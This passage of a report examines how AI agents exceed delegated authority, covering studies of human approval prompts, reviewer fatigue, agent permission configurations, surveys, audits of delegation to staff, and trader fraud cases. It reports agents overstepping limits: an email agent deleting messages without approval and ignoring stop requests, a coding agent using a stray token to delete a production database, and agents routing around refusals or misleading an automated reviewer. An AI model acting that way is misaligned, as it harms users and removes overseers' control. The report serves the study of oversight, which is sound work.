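Participants may have chosen "ask" because a category mixed actions they wanted with actions they did not, but 23 of 35 also chose it for private information, where both actions overstepped and "never" would have blocked nothing acceptable. They could not know in advance which actions would come up. Some also changed their minds when the prompt arrived. Participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts for a type of action they had earlier said the assistant should never take. People in all three groups reported feeling about equally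 in control.

Yan cannot explain why people with their own rules approved more. The study used an imaginary day, and nobody's money was at stake. Yan also recruited some participants later, all for the own-rules group, but the result was similar without them.

The result is also difficult to apply to organisations because each participant was the principal, and a principal who approves a lounge pass has arguably granted the agent new authority. The experiment therefore measures how firmly people hold an agent to their original request. An employee who approved the same purchase with company money might be overstepping along with the agent.

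### What practitioners say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people who use agents at work how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one description of their habits.

| Reported habit | Share of 107 respondents |
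|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

These answers are self-reported by volunteers recruited largely through professional contacts and social media. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, so the share of people who say they read carefully probably overstates how many do. The answers are more useful as evidence of where people try to focus, which is on actions that are hard to undo or that don't fit the task. People pay less attention when requests are familiar or a deadline is close. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver some work said they read nothing.

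Interviewees also described overstepping that no prompt would have caught. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace while asking it to change a single project, and the agent changed other projects too. Another refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. A "no" can rule out one command or the whole purpose behind it, and the prompt does not let the user specify which. Salerno and colleagues recommend separating these two kinds of refusal, and warn against treating repeated approval as a preference that software can learn from.

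### What the approver can see

Even an attentive person may lack the information to decide whether to approve an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request for approval to run a set-up script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the recipient and the tool are both permitted.

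Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them violations, with one of four displays. They approved 55.0% of the violations with an ordinary prompt, 43.3% when it also showed the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when the display included the user's original instruction and a full log. The approval rate for violations fell to 24.2% when the display also stated the consequence, such as that the attachment contained the full invoice data. Most of the improvement came from adding the details, instruction and log. The further drop from stating the consequence may be due to chance, and stating it made no difference for violations that depended on several earlier steps.

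The median decision took 33 seconds with the better prompt, which stated the consequence, and 16 seconds with the ordinary one, so answering a hundred of the better prompts would take nearly an hour. Approval of legitimate requests also fell slightly, from 91.7% to 85.8%.

This approach would help with the three £4,000 laptop orders from the purchasing example, because the manager's prompt for the third order would state that it completes a £12,000 purchase. A prompt describing the third order alone would show only a permitted supplier and a permitted amount.

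With ordinary prompts, people refused 45% of the violations in this experiment and 59.6% of the overstepping in Yan's, but only 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that problems were rarer in Anthropic's experiment. Something was wrong with half the requests in this experiment and seven of 18 in Yan's, but with only one prompt per session in Anthropic's. Ordinary work is probably closer to Anthropic's experiment, so people may refuse less in daily use than the two higher rates suggest.

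### Plans, limits and exceptions

The same Claude Code users who approve 97% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before it starts, so users can compare it with what they wanted. But users often reject a plan only because they want the work done differently, so the 39% does not measure how much overstepping they catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later command.

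A sensible-looking plan can make errors harder to see. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people who checked a web-browsing agent's work. Those who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent's process was "reasonable". A new display helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Approving a plan can therefore settle the purpose and scope of the work, but a separate check is needed to make sure the agent keeps to them.

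People can also set good limits when the case is concrete. Li and colleagues asked 16 participants to write limits for three tasks in their own words, such as never sending a particular tax form to others. The system turned 45 of the 48 limits into working rules and failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". Yan's participants had to make one choice for everything that counted as spending or deleting, and mostly put the decision off. A delegation scheme should therefore ask for limits on named files, recipients and amounts.

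That leaves the exceptions, which no plan or limit settles in advance. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches everything up to a capacity *C* and then tires. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

With a capacity of 25, the simulated reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions after 50 reviews. When this reviewer was sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it was sent 64% of actions. This result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The simulation also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches every dangerous action, which is far too generous, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early in a session. It does show why more approval prompts can reduce safety, because reviewing harmless actions uses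 up attention that may be needed for dangerous ones.

Companies are moving towards asking people for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants to send people only higher-impact or uncertain actions. Trębacz and colleagues give an example in which OpenAI's programming agent took 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no approval. An automated reviewer examined the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. A person can read three prompts carefully, but the automated reviewer may have approved actions that the person would have refused.

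### Why a person should still approve consequential actions

The results with Anthropic's testers are a good reason to stop relying on people to spot destructive commands among routine ones, but a weaker reason to remove people from decisions about authority. If an agent with a £5,000 spending limit tries to order £12,000 of laptops, the order may be safe, and an automated check for danger would rightly find nothing wrong. Someone who holds the decision right still has to decide whether the firm should buy the laptops. If the check alone lets the order through, the firm has made a purchase that nobody with authority approved.

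Some mistakes also cannot be repaired later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that somebody has to assess an agent's actions as they happen, because reviewing its output does not reliably reveal errors and no test before deployment can cover everything a flexible agent might do. Automated checks can do part of this, but their developers do not claim that they are enough. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead OpenAI's automated reviewer into approving commands. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers or the business depend on.

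Such an approval has to come before the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls a request made after an irreversible action "notification rather than control". The approver also needs the authority to grant it, a statement of what the action will do, and few enough requests to read each one.

None of these experiments tested that arrangement with people responsible for real money or real systems, so it is unknown how much such people would catch. An organisation could find out by using Anthropic's method, which would mean occasionally showing approvers a request they should refuse, making sure approving it has no effect, and counting the refusals.

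## Measurements, surveys and audits of current practice

An organisation can count how often its approvers refuse an action only if its agents must request approval. This depends on how each agent is configured, and a configuration's name may not reliably indicate whether approval is required.

### Who can act alone

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 configurations of the programming agents Codex (from OpenAI), Gemini CLI (from Google) and OpenCode. The researchers listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace or reading a credentials file. They worked out which participants could bring about each outcome, alone or together, by inspecting the products' code and running experiments on synthetic data. The participants were the agent, its helpers, the user who approves requests, and in some configurations a second model that reviews those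 requests.

They explain their measures with three versions of a payment desk. In each, the outcome is compensation reaching a client's account. In system A, the case handler has no access to payments, so nobody can pay. In system B, the handler can pay directly. In system C, the handler can only request a payment and a reviewer can only approve one. Requesting and approving don't count as outcomes because neither puts money in the account.

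For each outcome, the method looks for groups that can bring it about but would fail if any member dropped out. System authority is the share of listed outcomes that at least one such group can achieve. Authority separation is the size of the smallest group, averaged over the achievable outcomes. The third measure scores each participant *p*:

*a*(*p*) = (1/*n*) × Σ 1/*d*(*p*, *x*)

Here *n* is the number of outcomes on the list, and *d*(*p*, *x*) is the size of the smallest such group that includes *p* and can achieve outcome *x*. A participant therefore scores 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, and 0 if it cannot contribute.

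| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest group that can pay | None | Handler | Handler and reviewer |
| System authority | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Authority separation | Undefined | 1 | 2 |
| Handler's score | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The table below applies the first two measures to some of the real configurations.

| Configuration | Outcomes possible, of 599 | Possible for one participant alone | Average participants needed |
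|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, with approval by the user or a model | 597 | 318 | 1.47 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 537 | 1.00 |
| Gemini, Default | 552 | 79 | 1.86 |
| Gemini, Default with model review | 552 | 11 | 2.84 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 1.01 |
| Gemini, Yolo with model review | 552 | 11 | 1.99 |

Full access adds only two outcomes to those Codex can achieve, but it raises the share Codex can achieve alone from 53% to 100%. Codex's own score rises from 0.76, or (318 + 279/2)/599, to 1.

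Suppose a firm's rules require a person to approve certain changes, and an engineer switches Codex to full access to avoid the prompts. 279 outcomes then no longer need a second participant, but the firm's authority register still lists a human approver for them. A test of only what the agent can do would find almost nothing new. The gap is silent because the agent never sends the requests that the approver might have refused.

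Two modes with the same name can also differ greatly. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts how its main agent edits files, but allows exactly the same outcomes as the ordinary Build mode. Gemini's Plan mode cuts the possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

Adding agents does not necessarily add checks. A helper that Codex starts can inherit the main agent's permissions, which makes it another participant that can act alone. Model review in Gemini does add a check because the reviewing model has to take part, and in Yolo mode this review lowers the main agent's score from 0.92 to 0.47. Codex's reviewing model is also a check, but it adds risk because it can achieve 134 of the outcomes by itself.

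Chen and colleagues use "authority" to mean something closer to permission as section one defined it. Their method does not compare the outcomes with any grant, so an agent with a score of 1 may have its principal's authority for every outcome on the list or for none. The method also gives every outcome equal weight, regardless of how much harm it could do, and counts even a careless reviewer as a full participant. Chen and colleagues note that people accept most permission prompts, so requiring a second participant may stop very little. If the researchers overlooked a way to achieve an outcome, the real system authority could be higher and fewer participants could be needed.

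### How much users let agents do without asking

*AuthorityLens* describes what each mode allows but not how many people choose it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experience may not explain the whole increase. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start. The figures also date from before Anthropic made its automated check the default. At that time, new users had to change a setting to avoid manual approval.

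Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it next stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but the data do not show that users notice when an agent exceeds its authority. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). A correction could concern an unauthorised action or just a mistake in the code.

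Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic classified why the agent stopped and found that 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Nobody knows how many other actions should have prompted such a request.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built. Claude, the company's model, classified each one:

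- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

The 73% figure for human involvement is an upper bound, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes detected involvement where there was none. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. A person who is involved may not have the authority to approve the action, or may not see it before it happens.

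Authority gaps that span several actions are also hard to see in these data, because Anthropic cannot reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session and so analyses each action in isolation. The three £4,000 laptop orders from the purchasing example would appear as three unrelated purchases. Some of the actions may also come from tests, and a customer may have someone review them later where Anthropic cannot see it.

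### Incidents that became public

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 failures and labelled 261 (38%) as boundary violations, in which the agent does more, or reaches further, than the user understood they had delegated.

The 695 items are publicly reported incidents from two databases that rely largely on news reports, so the 38% figure does not measure how often agents exceed their authority or how many organisations have had the problem. Wang and colleagues warn that the documented incidents probably over-represent severe harm, consumer products and English-language journalism.

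Many of the boundary violations also have little to do with delegated decisions. In 170 of the 261, the user was involved at every step. In one of these, an image tool lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. The other 91 involved agents that worked more independently, such as one that bought eggs when its user had asked it to find cheap ones. Boundary violations make up about 38% of the incidents at both levels of autonomy, so the label seems to cover any incident in which an AI product does something its user did not ask for.

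A narrower category, overextension of delegated authority, is closer to an authority gap. It covers permissions or decisions delegated for one purpose that gradually extend to others. Wang and colleagues found 44 such incidents, which make up 12% of the incidents with more independent agents (28 of 242) and 4% of the rest (16 of 453). This difference may mean that standing grants become more dangerous as agents do more, but the more independent agents are also newer, and journalists may have chosen different stories about them.

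An incident could have several labels, and 152 had one for failures that went undetected. This label covers only errors that affected later work or other people before anyone noticed. Someone had to notice an incident to report it, so the 152 do not include gaps that nobody ever noticed.

The two databases also do not record whether there was an approval step or how many actions the agent took between the last human input and the harm. An investigator therefore often cannot tell from an entry whether a control failed or never existed.

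### What organisations report about themselves

Surveys can reach organisations that have never appeared in the news. Many recent ones come from companies that sell security products, and the results depend heavily on the question asked.

The security company Illumio published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets, according to *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026). *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of the organisations now leave some matters to AI that a person had to approve a year earlier. This figure is widely reported as the share of organisations that let AI agents act without human sign-off, but a company could be included because it now lets an agent reset passwords. It may also have properly authorised the change, in which case there is no gap. When asked a more specific question,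 only about three in ten said they would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system with nobody checking its work.

Other surveys differ on how much autonomy organisations give their AI. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. Darktrace, another security company, asked security professionals about AI in their own operations centres. Only 14% let it take some action independently, and 70% required human approval. The first figure was higher among executives, 18% of whom believed their AI had this much autonomy. These results may all be accurate, because the surveys asked about different systems and kinds of decision.

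The same problem affects the second well-known figure from Illumio's survey, that only 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes. When asked more loosely about visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, 84% said they had it. The stricter question is better for finding authority gaps, since a single unrecorded action may be the one that exceeded the grant. Even 49% may be too high, because respondents were describing their own controls, and someone who has never seen an unrecorded action may conclude that there are none. Seeing an action is also not enough to establish who authorised it, as Mishra and Sharad's proof showed.

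Estimates of misbehaviour vary even more. In Illumio's survey, about a quarter of respondents had seen AI start an action that nobody had approved, and a similar share had seen it reach data it should not have. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that much higher figure from a survey by the research firm EMA. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 95% of companies had encountered "AI agent insider risk", based on a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix. A risk need not involve any unauthorised action, so the 95% figure is weak evidence of overstepping. All three surveys also count organisations, so a company with one stray action in a year counts the same as a company with a thousand.

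The answers about controls are more useful, because respondents had less reason to guess. Illumio asked respondents for their two main controls for AI. A quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, which was the least common answer. An Illumio executive told Zorz that companies find it hard to specify limits for a new agent and put it off until they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio benefits if customers worry about this, but the explanation fits the broad standing permissions that users gave programming agents in the previous section.

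The *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (Cybersecurity Insiders, 2026), produced for the security vendor Netskope, found that only 23% of organisations said they enforced AI security at the point of action. Another 31% relied mainly on written policies and employees' compliance, and 11% had nothing in place. If these answers are roughly right, most organisations lack the enforcement point that a structural check requires. The survey also found that 91% discover what an agent did only after it has acted, though the same would be true of most work that managers delegate to staff.

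Researchers with no product to sell have found somewhat more supervision. Anthropic cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, who found that agents in production tend to be simple and work under human supervision. That survey is already old for this subject. Like Salerno and colleagues' survey in the previous section, it relied on practitioners' own accounts rather than records of what their agents did.

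### Audits of delegation to staff

Public auditors can make that comparison for staff because they have access to both the schedule of delegations and the approvals. The Australian National Audit Office's *Financial Delegations for the Expenditure of Public Monies in FMA Agencies* tested a statistical sample of transactions from 2002–03 in five government agencies, each with about 350 to 730 staff, to check whether the person who approved each item of spending had the authority to do so.

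The auditors found that the wrong person had approved more transactions than they expected for such a routine control. They gave no error rate in their conclusion and left each chief executive to decide how many errors are acceptable. In most cases, officials had also not documented the approval of a spending proposal, which the law required. The missing records make it harder to measure how often the wrong person gave approval, since an auditor cannot check the authority of an unrecorded approver.

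Judging by the recommendations, one cause was that some staff worked from copies of the schedule that differed from the version the chief executive had approved. Another was that schedules did not always state what kind of spending a delegation covered or its monetary limit. The auditors also recommended that agencies tell staff about amendments, check that credit card limits matched the schedule, and give payment staff a way to confirm that the right delegate had approved each payment.

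All five agencies delegated authority to posts, not to named people. This handles resignations and temporary appointments well, because the authority passes to whoever holds the post. But someone checking an old approval has to know who held the post that day. One agency, which administered pensions, kept its schedule of delegations in the human resources system and could list the current holder of each one at any time. Restructuring causes a different problem, because it can abolish a post that has authority under the schedule.

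Staff can act without authority even when delegation documents are up to date. The Tasmanian Audit Office's *Delegations in Government Agencies, Local Government Delegations and Overseas Travel* (2006) found that almost all the agencies had current documents, but that officers had still approved some transactions without the appropriate delegation. This is what one would expect if nothing in the payment process checks approvals against those documents.

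For the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Targeted Annual Core Control Self-Assessment Audit in Small Departments* (2024), 42 small departments rated their own controls, and auditors then checked three of them.

| Check | First department | Second department | Third department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation documents appropriate, current and approved | 67% | 100% | 75% |
| Staff completed the required training | 81% | 92% | 17% |

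These percentages measure compliance with rules about delegation, and do not mean that a third of the first department's decisions lacked authority. All three departments had a delegation chart signed by the minister. The rules require departments to review the chart at least once a year, but the auditors found little documentation of these reviews. Some employees also received or used their authority before completing the training for it.

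The audit comes closest to testing actual decisions in its section on grants and similar payments, which covered two departments. One check was whether someone with proper authority had made each payment, on time, for the correct amount and to the right recipient. One department complied in 90% of cases and the other in all of them. The audit combines the four requirements into one figure, so it is unclear whether any of the failures involved a lack of authority.

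The auditors offer two explanations for the weaker results on delegation. The first is that payments to outside bodies are a core activity and attract scrutiny, whereas maintaining delegations is back-office work. The second is that larger departments had more specialised staff. Three departments are too few to represent the other 39, and in a very small department one or two cases can change a percentage considerably.

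For delegation, only about half of the Canadian departments' self-ratings matched the auditors' ratings, and where they differed, the departments tended to rate themselves higher. In 22% of the mismatches, a department claimed high compliance where the auditors found low. These departments had detailed instructions and knew that someone might check their answers. Companies that answer an anonymous survey about AI have no such instructions and expect no check, so readers should probably discount their claims of full visibility at least as much.

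In the Department of Justice Canada's *Report on the Audit of the Delegation of Financial Authorities* (2014), auditors judged the overall framework adequate but identified key areas of medium risk. The department met the requirement that people with delegated authority must not redelegate it, but only partly met the requirements on training and on delegating to posts that match people's responsibilities.

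Some audits find high error rates because the auditors look where they expect trouble. The journalist Anthony Klan reports that the Australian National Audit Office examined 44 card purchases that Federal Court staff made from alcohol merchants in 2022–23 and found that 90% lacked proper approval. The finding is serious, but the rate cannot be applied to the court's ordinary spending.

### Looking where nothing was flagged

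In an audit of New South Wales agencies, almost 21% of approvals and acquittals (the paperwork that accounts for a purchase) came a month or more after the spending, according to Inside State Government's *NSW agencies fall short in grants, consultants, purchasing cards and AI audit*. They covered about A$350 million. If the buyer needed prior approval, the spending went unauthorised for at least that month. The late signature then made the file look complete, so only the dates would reveal the gap.

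The same auditors found about 9,350 card transactions above the A$10,000 limit that state policy recommends, worth A$137 million in total. A search for large amounts finds these easily, but it would miss an A$15,000 purchase split into two transactions under the limit.

Checking a random sample of items that raised no alarm can reveal some of what such searches miss. Wang and colleagues read a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 incidents their search had not selected and found that 23 belonged in their study. At that rate, the search had missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of all the relevant ones in the two databases. An organisation could similarly draw a random sample of its agents' actions that passed every check and ask the principals whether they had authorised each one. The reviewer would need the original instruction as well as dates and amounts.

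Even a random sample can include only recorded actions. To find an unrecorded contract that a manager signed on paper, an auditor has to look outside the organisation's records, for example by asking suppliers what agreements they hold. Similarly, to find an AI agent's unlogged actions, the auditor has to compare its log with the records of the services it used.

Decisions that nobody made are even harder to detect, because there is no supplier or service to check with. The Canadian auditors did notice when evidence of annual reviews was missing, because the rules required one review a year. They could not always tell whether a department had skipped the review or only failed to record it. For most decisions, no rule sets an expected number, so an auditor who finds none has no reason to think any are missing.

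## Case reports: traders and AI agents who exceeded their authority

After a gap causes a disaster, investigators can often reconstruct what an auditor would have missed, including the warnings that people explained away. But like the incident databases in the previous section, case reports cover only gaps that someone discovered, so they cannot show how common gaps are.

Two of the best-documented cases involve traders, one at the British merchant bank Barings and one at the French bank Société Générale. Three newer cases involve AI agents.

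### Barings: a trader in charge of his own records

Nick Leeson ran Barings' Singapore business in futures, which are agreements to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Futures on the same Japanese share index traded in both Singapore and Osaka, and Barings authorised Leeson to buy in the cheaper market while selling the same amount in the more expensive one. According to the case study *Not Just One Man*, he could also carry out clients' orders, but he was not allowed to sell options, which can expose the seller to unlimited losses. Because matched trades carry little risk, Barings set no limit on the size of either side.

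Leeson's permissions went much further than this grant. He was both head trader and head of the back office, the staff who record trades, settle them and check them against outside records. In July 1992, he had a systems consultant remove account 88888 from the daily reports to London, and he used the account for unauthorised trades. He traded between this account and an authorised one at the market price, then had the settlement staff change the prices in the books. Over four days in January 1995, this gave one authorised account about ¥2.2 billion in false profits and left account 88888 with the matching losses.

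| Period | Profit Leeson reported | Actual loss | Total loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million | £208 million |
| 1995, until the collapse | £18.6 million | £619 million | £827 million |

Leeson could hide the losses from the reports, but he still needed money to cover them. Exchanges require traders to deposit cash, called margin, against possible losses. By the end of 1994, the bank's London and Tokyo offices had sent its Singapore office $354 million, and they sent another $835 million in the next two months. The requests from Singapore were usually for round sums, split equally between clients' trades and the bank's own. Treasury staff in London knew such a split was implausible, but the group treasurer blamed poor book-keeping.

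The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament that nobody had independently checked these requests (Hansard, 1995). Barings believed it was lending clients more than £300 million, yet it held only about £31 million of their collateral.

Two other warnings concerned Leeson more directly. In August 1994, internal auditors called his dual role "an excessive concentration of powers". They recommended that he give up four duties, including supervising the back office and signing off the reconciliations with the exchange. A regional manager told them that Leeson would stop immediately, but he never did. In January 1995, the Singapore exchange wrote to Barings about a shortfall of roughly $116 million in account 88888. The same manager let Leeson draft the reply.

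Several people could have stopped Leeson, but each thought someone else was responsible. His managers in Singapore believed he answered to the heads of his business line elsewhere, who later disagreed about which of them had supervised him day to day. Clarke told Parliament that nobody at Barings accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities for the whole of 1994. Barings therefore had both kinds of authority gap, because Leeson was trading without a grant and nobody clearly held the decision right to stop him.

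In February 1995, a settlements clerk from London discovered that Leeson's breakdown of the funding requests was meaningless. By then Japanese shares had fallen sharply after the Kobe earthquake, and Leeson had bet heavily on a recovery. Administrators took over Barings on 26 February. Closing his positions raised the total loss to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). The group's recorded capital was about £350 million.

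The British inquiry blamed failed controls and confused management, but Leeson declined to take part and legal obstacles kept some documents in Singapore. Singapore's own investigators were harsher, accusing former top executives of deliberately covering up warning signs, according to The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings*. *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report* describes their finding that the group's securities company received details of the margin calls on all the Singapore trades every day. If the investigators were right, people in London had evidence of the gap and failed to act on it.

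### Société Générale: 74 alerts

Jérôme Kerviel traded turbo warrants, which let clients bet on the price of a share or index and become void if the price crosses a set level. His job was to quote prices for these warrants and hedge the bank's risk. From July 2007, he also traded competitors' warrants that seemed mispriced. His desk had a market risk limit of €125 million. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the report of the bank's internal inspectors, found that he had built positions of about €30 billion in 2007 and €49 billion in January 2008.

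Kerviel's manager checked the desk's net position against the limit, but the check failed because Kerviel had entered fictitious trades that seemed to cancel out the real ones. The inspectors counted 947 of these, as well as 115 false trades entered in pairs to hide profits he had already made. In one pair, Kerviel recorded buying 2,266,500 shares at €63 and selling them at €53, which created a false loss of €22.7 million without changing his position.

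Kerviel knew when the back office made its checks, although he did not run it as Leeson had. The bank reconciled trades with one of its subsidiaries only once a month, and it confirmed trades with a delayed start only a few days before they took effect. Kerviel cancelled his false trades before these checks.

He also used "provisions", accounting corrections that trading assistants were meant to enter, although the software let traders enter them too. The inspectors found nine that hid his profits. Blocking traders from entering provisions would have stopped at most two, because the other seven were entered under his assistant's login.

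The assistant belonged to a separate division and was meant to provide a first check on Kerviel. The inspectors saw signs of collusion, but they could not question the assistant during the criminal investigation and left the matter to the courts.

The inspectors also looked for emails in which control staff had reported an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. They found 74 alerts, 39 directly linked to the fraud, 25 indirectly linked and ten with no established link. The table shows some of the warnings that staff and managers received in 2007, including one from outside the bank.

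| Month | What someone noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| April | A €95 million gap between the trading and accounting figures | Kerviel gave an incoherent explanation, and two managers who knew of the problem did not react |
| June | Differences of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between the bank's records and its subsidiary's | The accountants accepted that someone had entered the wrong trading partner |
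| July | Two loans of €500 million to Kerviel's main account | A manager asked only whether he needed to renew them |
| October | The desk was €10 million over its risk limit | Kerviel answered the email himself, and his manager did not look into the cause |
| November | The Eurex exchange asked about his trades, including purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion in two hours | Compliance staff passed on Kerviel's explanations |

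The bank's systems did produce alerts, so these were not silent gaps in the strict sense. The control staff mostly followed their rules, and the inspectors found only three cases where they had not. The procedures required them to clear up discrepancies, which they usually did by asking Kerviel. Once he cancelled or changed a trade, the discrepancy disappeared and they had nothing further to do. The procedures did not require them to check whether his answer was true, and they seldom told their superiors, even when the amounts were enormous.

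Kerviel's authority had also become unclear. From 2004, his manager tolerated bets that he opened and closed within a day, although they were unrelated to his assignment. The inspectors found no formal record of any limits on these bets. When the manager noticed an overnight position of about €10 million in 2005, he reprimanded Kerviel but did not record the reprimand.

That manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank left the post empty until April. In March, Kerviel approved the earnings of his own main account. His position in index futures grew from about €850 million on 24 January to about €5.5 billion by the end of March. The vacancy probably made this easier, but the next manager also failed to catch him.

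The bank discovered the fraud because a copy of some false trades survived after Kerviel had cancelled them:

1. At the end of 2007, eight fictitious trades with the subsidiary hid about €1.5 billion in profit. In early January, Kerviel had the trading partner in the records changed to an outside firm.
2. On 7 January, a daily report showed a very high risk from that firm. Kerviel cancelled the trades on 9 January, the alert vanished, and the risk staff considered the matter closed.
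3. On 8 January, however, the back office had sent its data to the finance department, which had to calculate how much capital the bank needed. The eight trades were still in that copy when the staff ran the calculation on 15 January.
4. The finance staff could not understand Kerviel's explanations. He then named a different trading partner and supplied a forged confirmation.
5. A colleague suggested calling the supposed partner, and the bank learned that the trades were fictitious.

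The bank found the full position on 20 January and closed it over the next three days at a loss of €6.4 billion. The hidden profit from 2007 reduced the net loss to €4.9 billion.

That profit also shows how a serious gap can never appear in case reports. Kerviel had closed his unauthorised index positions by 31 December 2007. If he had stopped then and found a lasting way to hide the gain, the bank might never have learned that he had exceeded his authority by tens of billions of euros.

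Inspectors at Société Générale, which had an interest in how they described the fraud, concluded that Kerviel's superiors did not know the size of his positions or how he hid them. According to Mediapart, Kerviel always insisted that his superiors knew of his excesses, which they denied. Even if he was right, their silence could not have given him valid authority for €49 billion in positions, because managers cannot pass on more authority than they hold.

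### An inbox and a forgotten instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete or archive, and told it to take no action without approval. But the agent had permission to delete emails, and it began deleting them. By Yue's account, it kept going after Yue sent messages from a phone telling it to stop, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

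Yue had tried the same arrangement on a small test inbox, where it worked. The real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the agent's conversation history, and Yue believes the instruction to wait disappeared in the process.

The limit on the agent's authority was therefore stored only in its working memory. The mail service recorded that the agent was allowed to delete emails, but not that it needed approval. Yue noticed the gap only by watching the agent work. Someone who left it running would have had to notice the missing emails.

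### PocketOS: a token that could do too much

PocketOS makes software for running car rental businesses. In April 2026, it gave the programming agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, a routine task in a staging environment (a private area for testing code). The agent found that its credentials did not match. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that instead of stopping, the agent searched unrelated files and found another token. It used this token to delete the company's production database and the backups stored with it.

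PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains at its hosting provider, Railway, but the token gave access to Railway's whole programming interface, including the command for deleting stored data. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, founder Jer Crane says that Railway gave no warning of this when PocketOS created the token, and that PocketOS would not have stored the token if it had known. The token's permission was too broad before the agent found it, and the gap went unnoticed because nobody had used the token to delete anything.

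Railway's system did not ask for confirmation or check whether the token was for testing or live data, according to Crane's account in Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to realistically step in.

The damage made the gap visible. Rental companies lost reservations and customer records, and PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup. Railway later restored the data from backups stored elsewhere. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). If the agent had used the same token to delete data that nobody needed, PocketOS might not have noticed the gap.

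When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. It may not have considered those rules when it acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards. Most of the published details come from Crane, who blames both vendors for the incident.

### The AI Security Institute: internet access for one purpose

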